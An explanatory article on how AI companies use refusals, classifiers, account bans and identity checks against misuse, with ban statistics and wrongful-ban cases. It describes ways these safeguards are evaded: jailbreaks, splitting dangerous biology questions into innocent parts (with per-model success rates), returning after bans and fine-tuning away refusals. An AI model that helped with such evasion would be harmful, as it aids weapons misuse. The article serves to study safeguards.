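# Account bans and identity checks as safeguards against misuse of AI assistants

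## The layers between a user and a harmful answer

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer written requests and increasingly carry out tasks for users. The companies that run them forbid some uses, including help with biological weapons and with attacks on computer systems, and enforce those rules with measures called misuse safeguards. The most familiar safeguard is refusal, in which the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. Companies also ban accounts that keep making forbidden requests, and some check users' identities before or during access. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. That figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted dangerous help, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other breaches of its terms, such as use from regions it doesn't serve.

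Whether these measures work is harder to establish. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers increasingly rely on safeguards but that there is no agreed way to judge them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest published method for evaluating safeguards that include bans and identity checks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one describes a hypothetical developer. Most of the developer's safeguards have counterparts at real companies, but the testing arrangements and numbers are proposals.

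### The path of one request

Someone who asks an assistant for help with a step in making a dangerous pathogen usually has to log in first, which ties whatever they type to an account. That account may be linked only to an email address. An identity check ties it to a person, for example by comparing a government ID with a live selfie. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC, and AI companies have borrowed the term. The hypothetical developer uses a service like login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. The check is meant to make it difficult for a person who has lost one account to open a second, and trying to do so probably arouses suspicion.

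The message then goes to the input classifier, a separate model that reads requests and blocks or records the harmful ones. In the example safety case, it runs on every request, immediately rejects harmful ones and logs the incidents. Each decision applies to a single message.

If the message passes, it reaches the assistant, which may refuse. Developers train the model to refuse by having it imitate examples of declined requests or by rewarding answers that follow written principles. The assistant reads each new message together with the earlier conversation, so a refusal can be based on where the conversation has been heading as well as on the latest message.

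If the assistant does answer, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together, because a question that looks innocent can still draw out a harmful answer. According to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a classifier trained for this job can check an answer while the assistant is still producing it, so the text may stop halfway. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a gentler option than blocking, in which a classifier that detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware can trigger extra instructions that steer the model toward a harmless answer.

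Each decision so far has been about a piece of text, and the user can type another. But a flag stays with the account as a record that one of its requests looked like misuse. Some flags appear only after the conversation has ended. Anthropic describes two sets of classifiers, one that blocks in real time and a more powerful one that works offline, looking for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what its safeguards should block) and attempts at them. The likely reason for the split is that running a large model before every answer would be slow and expensive. A person can therefore get a harmful answer today and be flagged for it later. The layers that judge text have failed in that case, but the company can still act on the account.

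A company can temporarily suspend an account that accumulates flags, or ban it and end the user's access. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated systems and human reviewers working together in this process, which may lead to a suspension and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. A company can also try to act against the person behind the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists disabling the account, banning the same user's other accounts and stopping them from opening new ones. The last two measures require the company to recognise a person across accounts, which identity checks can help it do.

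An account's history can also change how the assistant treats its next message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary and monitoring that takes in more context for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. The assistant can therefore answer a borderline question from one user and refuse the same question from another.

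### Three classes of safeguard

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, sorts safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep threat actors out of the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

| Safeguard | Class | What it decides about | What the user loses when it works |
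|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | System | A single message | One attempt |
| Refusal | System | A request within its conversation | One attempt |
| Output classifier | System | A request together with its answer | One attempt |
| Account ban | Access | An account | The account |
| Identity check | Access | A person | An easy way to get another account |
| Jailbreak patching | Maintenance | A technique | A method that used to work |

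Patching is the only layer that a request doesn't pass through. In the example safety case, the developer collects jailbreaks from its own output classifiers, online reports and a bounty programme. It adds these jailbreaks to the training data for the assistant and the classifiers, and updates these models every 24 hours.

The identity check is better classed as an "access" safeguard than a "maintenance" one, because it keeps a particular person out and a company can also require it before anybody has misbehaved. The "maintenance" label is defensible, since the check's main purpose in the example safety case is to keep bans effective.

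### Why each layer is weak alone

A user whose request is refused can try again. How much that matters depends on how often the model fails to refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If we assume, as a simplification, that each attempt is independent and has the same odds, the chance that Astra refuses all of *n* attempts is 0.915 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the eighth attempt. On average, the first success would take about 12 tries for Astra and between two and three for Sol.

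The real odds could be higher or lower than this. Attempts aren't independent, because people learn from refusals, which improves their chances, and there may be some requests the model never answers however often somebody asks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that its jailbreak tests target the model without the classifiers that guard it in production, so they measure only one layer. Its fixed test set consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier OpenAI models, so ordinary traffic would produce far fewer failures. One of the card's tests does account for repetition, by giving the attacker *n* attempts and passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

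Classifiers further reduce the odds of a harmful answer, but they too leave a blocked user free to send another message. They can also miss a harmful project if someone spreads it over several accounts or over requests that each look benign. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this limitation for one common type of classifier. A company can't simply make classifiers stricter, because those that catch more misuse also block more legitimate work, including that of students and medical researchers.

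The worst case is a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request. Clymer and colleagues define it as a mechanical recipe that turns any question into a version the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Someone who has one no longer needs to keep retrying and hoping for luck, and can get a long series of answers unless the company notices and flags the activity or patches the jailbreak.

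Bans discourage retrying because users can lose their account for a failed attempt. This is a weak deterrent if they can open a new account in a few minutes. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers who build products on its models, explains how OpenAI can block an individual end user of such a product. It tells developers to have controls that prevent blocked users from "simply opening a new account", and says the blocks won't be effective without them.

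Bans also depend on detection. The company can ban an account only for conduct it learns about through a classifier, a reviewer or an outside report, so an undetected jailbreak does not lead to a ban.

An identity check makes an account hard to replace, but it doesn't limit what the user can ask for. A person with a genuine ID and a clean record can pass the check and then request whatever they like. If the company doesn't monitor requests or act on flags, it may hold the verified name of someone misusing the assistant and never learn of the misuse. Knowing that their name is on file may deter some people, though this benefit is difficult to measure.

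An example shows how much the layers strengthen each other. If the model still refuses 91.5% of the time, every refusal leaves a flag, and the third flag on an account brings a ban, then a user has about a 23% chance per account of getting one harmful answer, and on average loses a little over three accounts before the first success. If each replacement takes ten minutes, the bans delay this person by about half an hour. If an identity check stretches each replacement to two weeks, the delay is more than six weeks. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the return time, meaning the time a banned user needs to get a working account again. The ten minutes, the two weeks and the three-flag rule are invented, and finding realistic values is a large part of the work that Clymer and colleagues set their hypothetical developer.

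Delay helps only if causing the harm takes time. The example safety case concerns projects that need many requests over days or weeks, and it defines a misuse attempt as one on which a person has spent more than two weeks. If a few answers would be enough to do serious damage, a ban after the fifth request comes too late. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of argument is hard to make for such threats.

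### Who does the testing, and on what kind of model

To find out how long evasion takes, a developer needs a red team, a group of people it pays to try to defeat the safeguards in a test. OpenAI describes its expert red teamers in biology as working "end-to-end", against all of its defences at once, as a determined and well-resourced adversary would. The hypothetical developer instead tests bans separately, partly because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the example safety case, gives the general reason for testing components separately and then combining the results, which is that testing everything together is often impractical.

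In the example safety case, the red team stands in for a novice actor, someone with little or no relevant expertise and less than $30,000 to spend. An identity check that would stop a lone amateur for weeks may delay a criminal organisation or a state for only an afternoon, and the method does not cover such actors. The hypothetical developer has to argue separately that the assistant adds serious risk only when novices use it.

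Every layer that deals with accounts also depends on the assistant running on the company's own computers. The user sends a request over the internet and the company's machines produce the answer, so the company can read and record the exchange or cut off the user's access. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy. The copy requires no login and sends no flags back to the developer, so the developer can't ban anyone from using it.

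Refusals are part of the trained model, so they remain when someone copies the weights, but further training can easily remove them. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which training on as few as several dozen harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data or by making it unlearn the knowledge later. Filtering is difficult because vaccine research relies on the same biology, and modest retraining may reverse the unlearning. For open-weight models, Clymer and colleagues point to a different argument, that society can become robust enough to withstand the misuse, but they leave it outside their safety case. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights would also escape bans. The AI Security Institute leaves that problem out of its principles too, treating it as a matter of security against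 theft.

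## How an account comes to be banned

### From a flag to a ban

A ban for misuse usually begins with a flag. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), flags for Claude come from several classifiers that run alongside a conversation. Each classifier is a Claude model that Anthropic has prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. A single flag is weak evidence, because classifiers make mistakes and people type strange things for innocent reasons.

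The mildest response is a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists three common reasons for one: asking for forbidden content, trying to get around safety filters, and misusing the API, the interface through which programmers connect their own software to a model. Even a failed jailbreak can therefore count against an account. OpenAI calls a warning "a notice, not an immediate suspension", but further violations can bring restrictions or permanent deactivation, its term for a ban. Users who don't deal with a warning in the time allowed may also lose their account, according to OpenAI's page about deactivations.

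Suspension is a step between a warning and a ban. OpenAI imposes safety suspensions that temporarily limit access, and it has separate guidance for those that follow conversations about violence or child sexual abuse material. It also suspends an account to protect the owner when it suspects that someone else has broken in. Because an intruder may have committed the violations on an account, OpenAI asks people who appeal to give the dates of any suspected break-in.

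Anthropic has the same three steps but presents them as options, and its wording doesn't oblige it to start with the mildest. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, compares the company's documents and finds a firm promise of a warning before suspension only on a page about reporting and removing content. There is a good reason not to promise a warning every time, since somebody trying to make a pathogen would learn from it that the company had noticed, and they could go elsewhere before the ban came.

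Human reviewers also take part in these decisions, and in egregious cases OpenAI may report the user to the police. It is hard to find out how often that happens. The only outgoing reports that Anthropic counts on its transparency page concern child abuse. It sent 15,079 of them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Most of these (12,614) came from comparing uploaded files with a database of known images. That requires little judgement about what the user meant, whereas a suspected weapons project requires a great deal, since a student could ask the same questions.

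In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the value of a warning, suspension or ban depends on how long it delays a misuser. A warning causes no delay, a suspension delays misusers by at most its own length, and a ban delays them by the time they need to return. Real companies also use these steps for other purposes. OpenAI can deactivate accounts for scams, spam, infringing intellectual property, sharing a login or failing to complete an identity check. According to Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news repost that cites unnamed reports, Google banned hundreds of paying subscribers who used a third-party tool called OpenClaw, in order to protect the quality of its service. For most of these purposes a warning makes sense, because an ordinary user will probably read it and stop.

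None of the companies' help pages gives the number of flags that leads to a ban, probably because a misuser who knew the limit could stop just short of it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives one hint, linking API warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the customer's whole API account. A small fixed number of flags could hardly work for API customers. A business that sends a million requests on behalf of its own users would collect about 1,000 false flags even if classifiers wrongly flagged only one harmless request in a thousand. The threshold presumably has to depend on the rate of flags or on how serious they are.

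### Judging the account instead of the message

Misuse is hard to detect from a single message, because a harmful project can consist largely of harmless questions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who apply for remote jobs under false identities. Drafting a cover letter or preparing for an interview is harmless. The pattern becomes suspicious only when someone sees the same user writing many applications under different names.

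A study first released in June 2025 and since revised considers an attacker with two models. One is capable but refuses harmful requests, while the other has no safeguards but is too weak to complete a harmful task alone. The attacker splits the task into innocent-looking parts, submits them to the capable model, and uses the weak model to combine the answers.

To find out how much this helps, Brown and colleagues needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the capable model would refuse to answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. They discarded questions if several capable models that would answer them disagreed on the answer, if safety-trained Claude models didn't refuse them, or if the weak models got them right more than once in five tries. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800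 candidates. The table gives the percentage of these that an attacker got right with help from each capable model, using up to twelve calls to it per question.

| Capable model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

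GPT-5 refused nearly everything when asked directly and resisted jailbreaks much better than the other models, but splitting the questions still got the attacker half of the answers. Splitting made little difference for o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway. Better refusals therefore don't remove the need to watch accounts, and may leave splitting as the most attractive method for attackers.

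The attacker's gain with GPT-5 is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6%. Brown and colleagues define the gain as the success rate with the capable model minus the rate with the weak model alone, which was close to what guessing would score on a multiple-choice test. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also very different from carrying out a project in a laboratory. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

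Brown and colleagues next tested whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, could recognise the parts one at a time. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of these same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76 respectively.

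Brown and colleagues then tried judging users. From each simulated user's history of 10 to 400 messages, they kept up to 30 of the most suspicious and had a model read those together. A classifier given the user's most recent messages misses earlier evidence, because it can read fewer than 100 messages at once. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, went from 0.71 to 0.86. Llama-3-70B had been worse than the trained Llama Guard at judging single messages but was clearly better at judging users, probably because judging users depends on seeing how the messages fit together.

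An AUC of 0.86, though an improvement, isn't good enough to ban people automatically. In the experiments, false alarms became much more common when harmful messages made up a small part of a user's traffic. The test was unusually hard in one respect, because the harmless users were asking about neighbouring topics in hazardous biology, whereas most real users want help with emails and code. But real misusers are very rare, and a small error rate across a huge number of innocent users means many of them are wrongly flagged.

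All of this assumes the company can tie a user's messages to one stable identifier, such as an account. Someone who spreads a project over several accounts leaves less evidence on each. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but note that opening and verifying new accounts takes effort, and that switching between them may look suspicious. They suggest developers may want stronger identity or payment checks for this reason. Their experiments didn't include users with several accounts, so the improvement from 0.71 to 0.86 is what a company might gain if the assumption holds.

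### How many flags should lead to a ban

Whatever detector a company uses, it has to decide how much evidence is enough. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the company bans any account that collects three flags, and that each request has the same probability *p* of getting one, regardless of the others. The probability that *n* requests produce at least three flags is then:

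P(ban) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *n* *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½ *n* (*n* − 1) *p*² (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²

The three terms after the 1 are the probabilities of getting no flags, one flag and two flags.

| User | Flag rate per request | Requests counted | Probability of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| Innocent | 0.1% | 100 | 0.015% |
| Careless misuser | 50% | 10 | 95% |
| Careful misuser | 5% | 10 | 1% |
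| Careful misuser | 5% | 100 | 88% |

Even a system that wrongly flags only one innocent request in a thousand can ban many innocent users. If three flags trigger a ban and flags never expire, about one innocent user in twelve (8%) loses the account within 1,000 requests, which a heavy user could send in a few weeks. If the count restarts after every 100 requests, the risk over all 1,000 falls to about 0.15%, roughly fifty times lower.

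The shorter count does little harm with careless misusers, who rarely get past ten requests. A careful misuser almost never draws three flags in ten requests. The third flag comes on average at the 60th request, after the classifier has missed 57 others. The ban probably comes too late to stop a project that needs only 20 answers.

Because misusers are rare, innocent people can outnumber them among those banned. Suppose a million users, including 100 careful misusers, each send 100 requests. The company bans about 88 of the misusers and about 150 innocent people. If everybody sends 1,000 requests and the flags never expire, it bans practically all the misusers along with about 80,000 innocent people. Human review is most useful here. A small team could read 238 accounts with some care, but 80,000 would require either a very large team or very quick decisions.

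Assuming that flags are independent also makes the system look more accurate than it is, because false flags tend to fall on the same people, whose work keeps triggering them. In a forum post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' résumés to screen them for jobs in offensive security. OpenAI rejected the appeal. The story is unverified but plausible. If a classifier flagged 5% of the recruiter's requests, the recruiter would have an 88% chance of being banned within 100 requests, the same as the careful misuser. Changing the number of flags required for a ban can't separate two people with the same flag rate, so a person or a better model has to read what they wrote.

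### Anthropic's ban figures

Companies don't publish how often they flag accounts by mistake. The closest available figures are Anthropic's half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rounded numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
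| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. These figures aren't really enough to conclude that Anthropic became much more vigilant or much more careless.

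Anthropic's totals of banned accounts mix very different offences, and Anthropic doesn't break them down. Its reports for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which forbids harmful uses. Anthropic then added violations of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. The change may be only in the wording, because an older help page, *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, already lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

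The number of bans would be a doubtful measure of prevented misuse even if every ban were for a dangerous request. A misuser who opens ten accounts and loses them all adds ten bans to the count, but may have lost very little time. An identity check that kept the same person out after the first ban would reduce the count to one. A rise in bans can therefore mean that detection has improved, that more people are attempting misuse, or that bans aren't keeping people out.

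The share of bans overturned is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Of the 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, Anthropic restored 42,000, or 0.37%. If Anthropic restores accounts only when it has made a mistake, this is roughly the minimum share of bans that were wrongful. The real share could be much higher, because most banned users never appeal. Some of them know they broke the rules, while others may have given up or opened another account.

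Applying the 10.6% to every ban would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. That is probably too high, since people who think they are innocent have more reason to appeal than spammers with thousands of automatically created accounts. But Anthropic can also wrongly reject appeals, which would raise the estimate. The range from 42,000 to 1.2 million is too wide to be useful. To measure the error rate, Anthropic would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

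Appeals also create a safety risk that these statistics don't measure. A misuser with a convincing story may get a banned account back without having to open a new account. If reviewers become more lenient to help innocent users, they are likely to let more misusers back in too.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

The one clear case of wrongful suspensions on a larger scale happened at OpenAI in June 2026. Users reported a mass suspension, and OpenAI confirmed on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of the status entries, OpenAI began investigating on the afternoon of 5 June and later announced that it had restored access. It then found more affected users that evening and posted its final update the next morning, almost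 17 hours after the first. OpenAI gave neither the number of accounts nor the cause. A software fault could have suspended people who had no flags at all, so the incident is little evidence of how well OpenAI's classifiers work.

The appeals process seems to have worked badly. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron complained that people who had waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed immediately and lost could not get a second review. OpenAI's support staff replied that Madbaron's account had lost access a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. They also confirmed that they couldn't reverse a final appeal decision or start another review. One reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, but this looks like a slip for 5 June, the date of the incident on the status page, because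 Madbaron thought the ban had come on a Thursday, which fits 4 June.

Outsiders can't tell whether Madbaron's ban was justified. The rule about final decisions is worrying either way, because a company may discover a fault only after it has rejected some of the appeals that the fault caused. When another user, rvarella, asked about denied appeals in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's staff did offer further investigation. They acknowledged "a known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts and invited anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

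Much less evidence supports later complaints. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl described losing an account on 25 June, four days after renewing a subscription, and receiving only automated replies to appeals. OpenAI's staff moved the matter to a private support case without saying whether the company had made a mistake. OpenAI had an incident that day, but its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) concerns subscriptions and doesn't mention bans. OpenAI's own statements support only one claim of a mass suspension, the one on 5 June.

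Another wave of complaints followed in November 2026, some from subscribers who paid $200 a month. Several users suspected that OpenAI had reacted to their VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's staff directed them to the appeals process without explaining the bans. *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026), published by the Ukrainian finance site Minfin, found no confirmation of a mass campaign and no evidence that the cases had a common cause. Sina described a large-scale purge aimed mainly at resellers, accounts registered in bulk and people sharing payment cards or devices, but it relied on users' online posts.

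Claude users have similar complaints, and for businesses one decision can affect many people. According to a Tom's Hardware report cited in the blog post on Anthropic's bans, Belo, an Argentine startup, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts after what it called a vague notice of a policy violation. Anthropic confirms on its help page that it can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity even when a member's own account is in good standing, though members can request a review. Such a hold makes sense if the activity comes from the organisation as a whole, but one employee's conduct or one stolen login could also stop everyone's work.

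Complaints like these come from people with a stake in the outcome, and misusers have reason to claim innocence. The complaints still help show what limits bans. If a company loses paying customers whenever its classifiers are wrong, it will be tempted to require more flags before it bans an account, which gives careful misusers more time. Better review would ease that conflict, but some users doubt that anybody reads their appeals. According to the Russian-language report *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), one long-standing subscriber said that OpenAI had rejected two appeals automatically, one in about a minute.

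The same report mentions a Reddit user whom OpenAI banned apparently because it had linked the account to another it had closed earlier, not because of a flag on the account itself. OpenAI rejected the user's appeal after about an hour. Such a ban is wrong if the accounts belonged to two people who had merely shared a computer or a payment card.

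## How identity checks make a ban last

A shared computer or payment card is poor evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. An identity check gives a company better evidence, so it can ban the person, not only the account.

Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for identity checks in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024). He asked how an AI company could prevent catastrophes if people could still jailbreak its models. For a service that answered advanced biology questions, he proposed that users submit something like a passport. This would make it hard to have more than one account and would help the authorities prosecute would-be bioterrorists. The company would permanently ban anyone its reviewers caught and refer them to the FBI. It would also check later applicants for connections to banned people.

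With such a check in place, monitoring can be fairly unreliable and still work. Suppose a weapons project needs 100 requests and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches 99.4% of such projects before they finish. But this assumes that one catch ends the project. If the person can open another account after each ban, they lose about five accounts on average over 100 requests, and at ten minutes per replacement the total delay is under an hour.

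Greenblatt recognised that even at 0.6%, one person would probably succeed if more than 200 tried, so he suggested that the company shut down the service or tighten its monitoring once more than three FBI investigations were open. He also doubted that a company could demand passports from everyone who uses its main model, and without them it might not be able to ban users effectively. For cybercrime, he suggested instead that the company estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks if the damage grew too large.

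### From an email address to a registered business

Companies can ask for several kinds of proof. The stronger kinds generally cost honest users more.

| Check | What it proves | Cost to an honest user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | The user can read mail sent there | Almost nothing | One person can have many addresses |
| Phone number | The user can receive messages at that number | A minute, and some privacy | Bought or borrowed numbers |
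| Payment card | The card issuer accepts the payment | Billing details, and usually a fee | Borrowed or stolen cards |
| Government ID with live selfie | The person present resembles the photo on a document that looks genuine | A few minutes, an ID and a face scan | Forged documents, or people who lend or sell their identity |
| Verified organisation | A business exists and an identified person acts for it | Business records, often with a person's ID | Businesses that exist only on paper, or stolen company details |

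Checking an email address, phone number or payment card shows only that the user controls it, and one person can control several of each. These checks still help somewhat against banned users who try to return, because a new number or card takes time or money to get, and a careless person may reuse one that the company has already seen.

Requiring a government ID makes a ban much harder to evade, because most people have only a few IDs and all of them carry the same name. The selfie matters as much as the document, because without it anyone with a stolen passport could pass. A forgery may still get past the software, and a check at sign-up can't detect a willing helper who passes it honestly and then shares the account or hands it over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) mentions changes in an account's ownership as something for developers to consider,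 and suggests penalties for letting unauthorised people use a registered account.

Verifying an organisation comes last in the table because a forger has more to fake. It is less clear that this check makes a ban last longer. Many people may work under one verified organisation, and the person who showed ID may not be the one who misuses the model. Someone could also register a new business after a ban, and the ban would then hold only if the AI company recognised the person behind it.

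### Linking, suspicion and deterrence

Clymer and colleagues expect a returning user to face obstacles and suspicion. Greenblatt's passport check adds the threat of prosecution. A check can produce one of these three effects without the others.

A company needs an identity record from both the old account and the new one to link a new account to a banned person. If it bans someone who never showed ID, that person can later pass a check with a genuine passport, because there is no earlier record to match. The company also has to keep the old record for as long as the ban applies. Deleting ID data quickly protects users from leaks, but the company can then no longer recognise the people it has banned.

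Matching document numbers is simple, but many people have both a passport and a driving licence, with different numbers, so a banned user could return with the other document. Comparing faces avoids this problem but can produce false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If the company compares a new user's face with the faces of a million banned users, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one false match. To avoid banning innocent new users, it would need to check names, birth dates or other details as well as faces.

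A banned person who tries to get around the check may also draw attention, for example by submitting an altered document or a selfie that doesn't match it. OpenAI lists both among the common reasons for a failed verification, but the same list includes blurry, cropped and expired documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users can fix most failures by retaking the photo or using a different ID. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. If 5,000 of 100,000 honest users and 80 of 100 returning misusers fail at first, the misusers make up less than 2% of the failures. The company would also need other signs, such as a device previously used with a banned account.

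An identity check can deter misuse even by people who would pass it, because someone who has shown a passport knows that the company can give their name to the police. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how often governments ask for users' data, which gives some idea of how often authorities trace users.

| Government requests, July–December 2025 | Anthropic received | Anthropic gave data | OpenAI received | OpenAI gave data |
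|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and email address | 20 | 7 | 224 | 146 |
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 2 | 2 | 75 | 62 |
| Emergencies | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The 20 requests for account details that Anthropic received covered 55 accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the same months, so governments asked about roughly one account for every 26,000 bans. Some of the 55 may never have been banned. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received no requests in these three categories. OpenAI received over ten times as many as Anthropic in the second half of the year, but it has far more users.

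Tracing at a government's request has clearly been rare, so a spammer has little reason to fear it. The figures are much less informative about people planning mass murder, because the police would probably pursue them much harder. The figures also exclude reports that companies send to the police on their own initiative, and American national security requests, which companies may publish only in broad ranges (0–99 for Anthropic in 2024). All the figures date from before Anthropic introduced identity checks, when it often had little more than an email address to hand over.

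The strength of deterrence depends on what people believe about tracing, and few users will have read these reports. Some deterred misusers may switch to another company's assistant or to an open-weight model. In that case, the company that deterred them reduces its own risk more than the risk to everyone else.

### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. According to The News International's *Claude now wants your passport*, this made it one of the first large consumer AI providers to introduce formal identity checks. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the checks. The user photographs a physical document and may also have to take a live selfie. The software uses the selfie to make a facial geometry template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with the document.

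Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital licences, temporary paper IDs, and student or employee cards. In June 2026 it estimated that verification usually took less than five minutes. It has since added a check for organisations to its help page. They must give their legal name, address and registration number, along with the ID of a person acting for them.

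It is harder to find out what triggers a check. Anthropic mentions using "certain capabilities", routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures, but doesn't specify the capabilities or the warning signs. According to vc.ru's *Anthropic начала запрашивать паспорт в «некоторых сценариях» использования Claude*, a Russian-language report on the launch, some users were asked for verification mid-conversation, while others received emails about activity that resembled a minor's. A later Russian-language report, The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, attributes the requests to suspicious activity and occasional spot checks.

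Anthropic then revised its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The new wording, which the policy archive ConductAtlas reproduces, adds a category called "Verification Data". This covers an image of the ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, facial geometry templates and the result of the check.

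According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026), a spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. These users could appeal by proving who they were, instead of losing access. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gives the same explanation. However, the help page also allows identity checks on users who haven't been flagged, either as a spot check or when they ask to use certain capabilities.

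When a flagged user shows a passport, Anthropic gets a name for an account it already has some reason to distrust, so a later ban has a better chance of lasting. The passport doesn't show that the flag was wrong, since a student and a terrorist can both have one. Because Anthropic checks flagged users rather than everyone, most users never have to show ID. However, a flagged user can decline, abandon the account and open another. Users whom Anthropic bans outright may never have shown ID either. If so, it has no document to compare with the next one they submit.

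One anecdote suggests that returning after a ban can be easy. In Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026), a Russian-language report, Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian company, said that a banned employee registered a new account and carried on working. A single case isn't enough to estimate how long returning takes, and this employee probably wasn't trying to misuse anything. But a dangerous user could presumably have done the same.

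Persona holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them, and can look at the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems. On its help page, Anthropic doesn't give the retention period or explain whether it compares new documents with those of banned users. It promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are. Recognising a banned person arguably counts as confirming who someone is, but a clearer statement would help users and anyone trying to judge how long the bans last.

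Anthropic's documents also differ on when it may pass data to the police. Anthropic promises on its help page not to share identity data outside the company and its fraud prevention partners unless the law requires it. Its privacy policy lets it share personal data in general more freely, including when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. The policy therefore gives would-be misusers more reason to fear that their data will reach the police.

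### OpenAI's verified organisations

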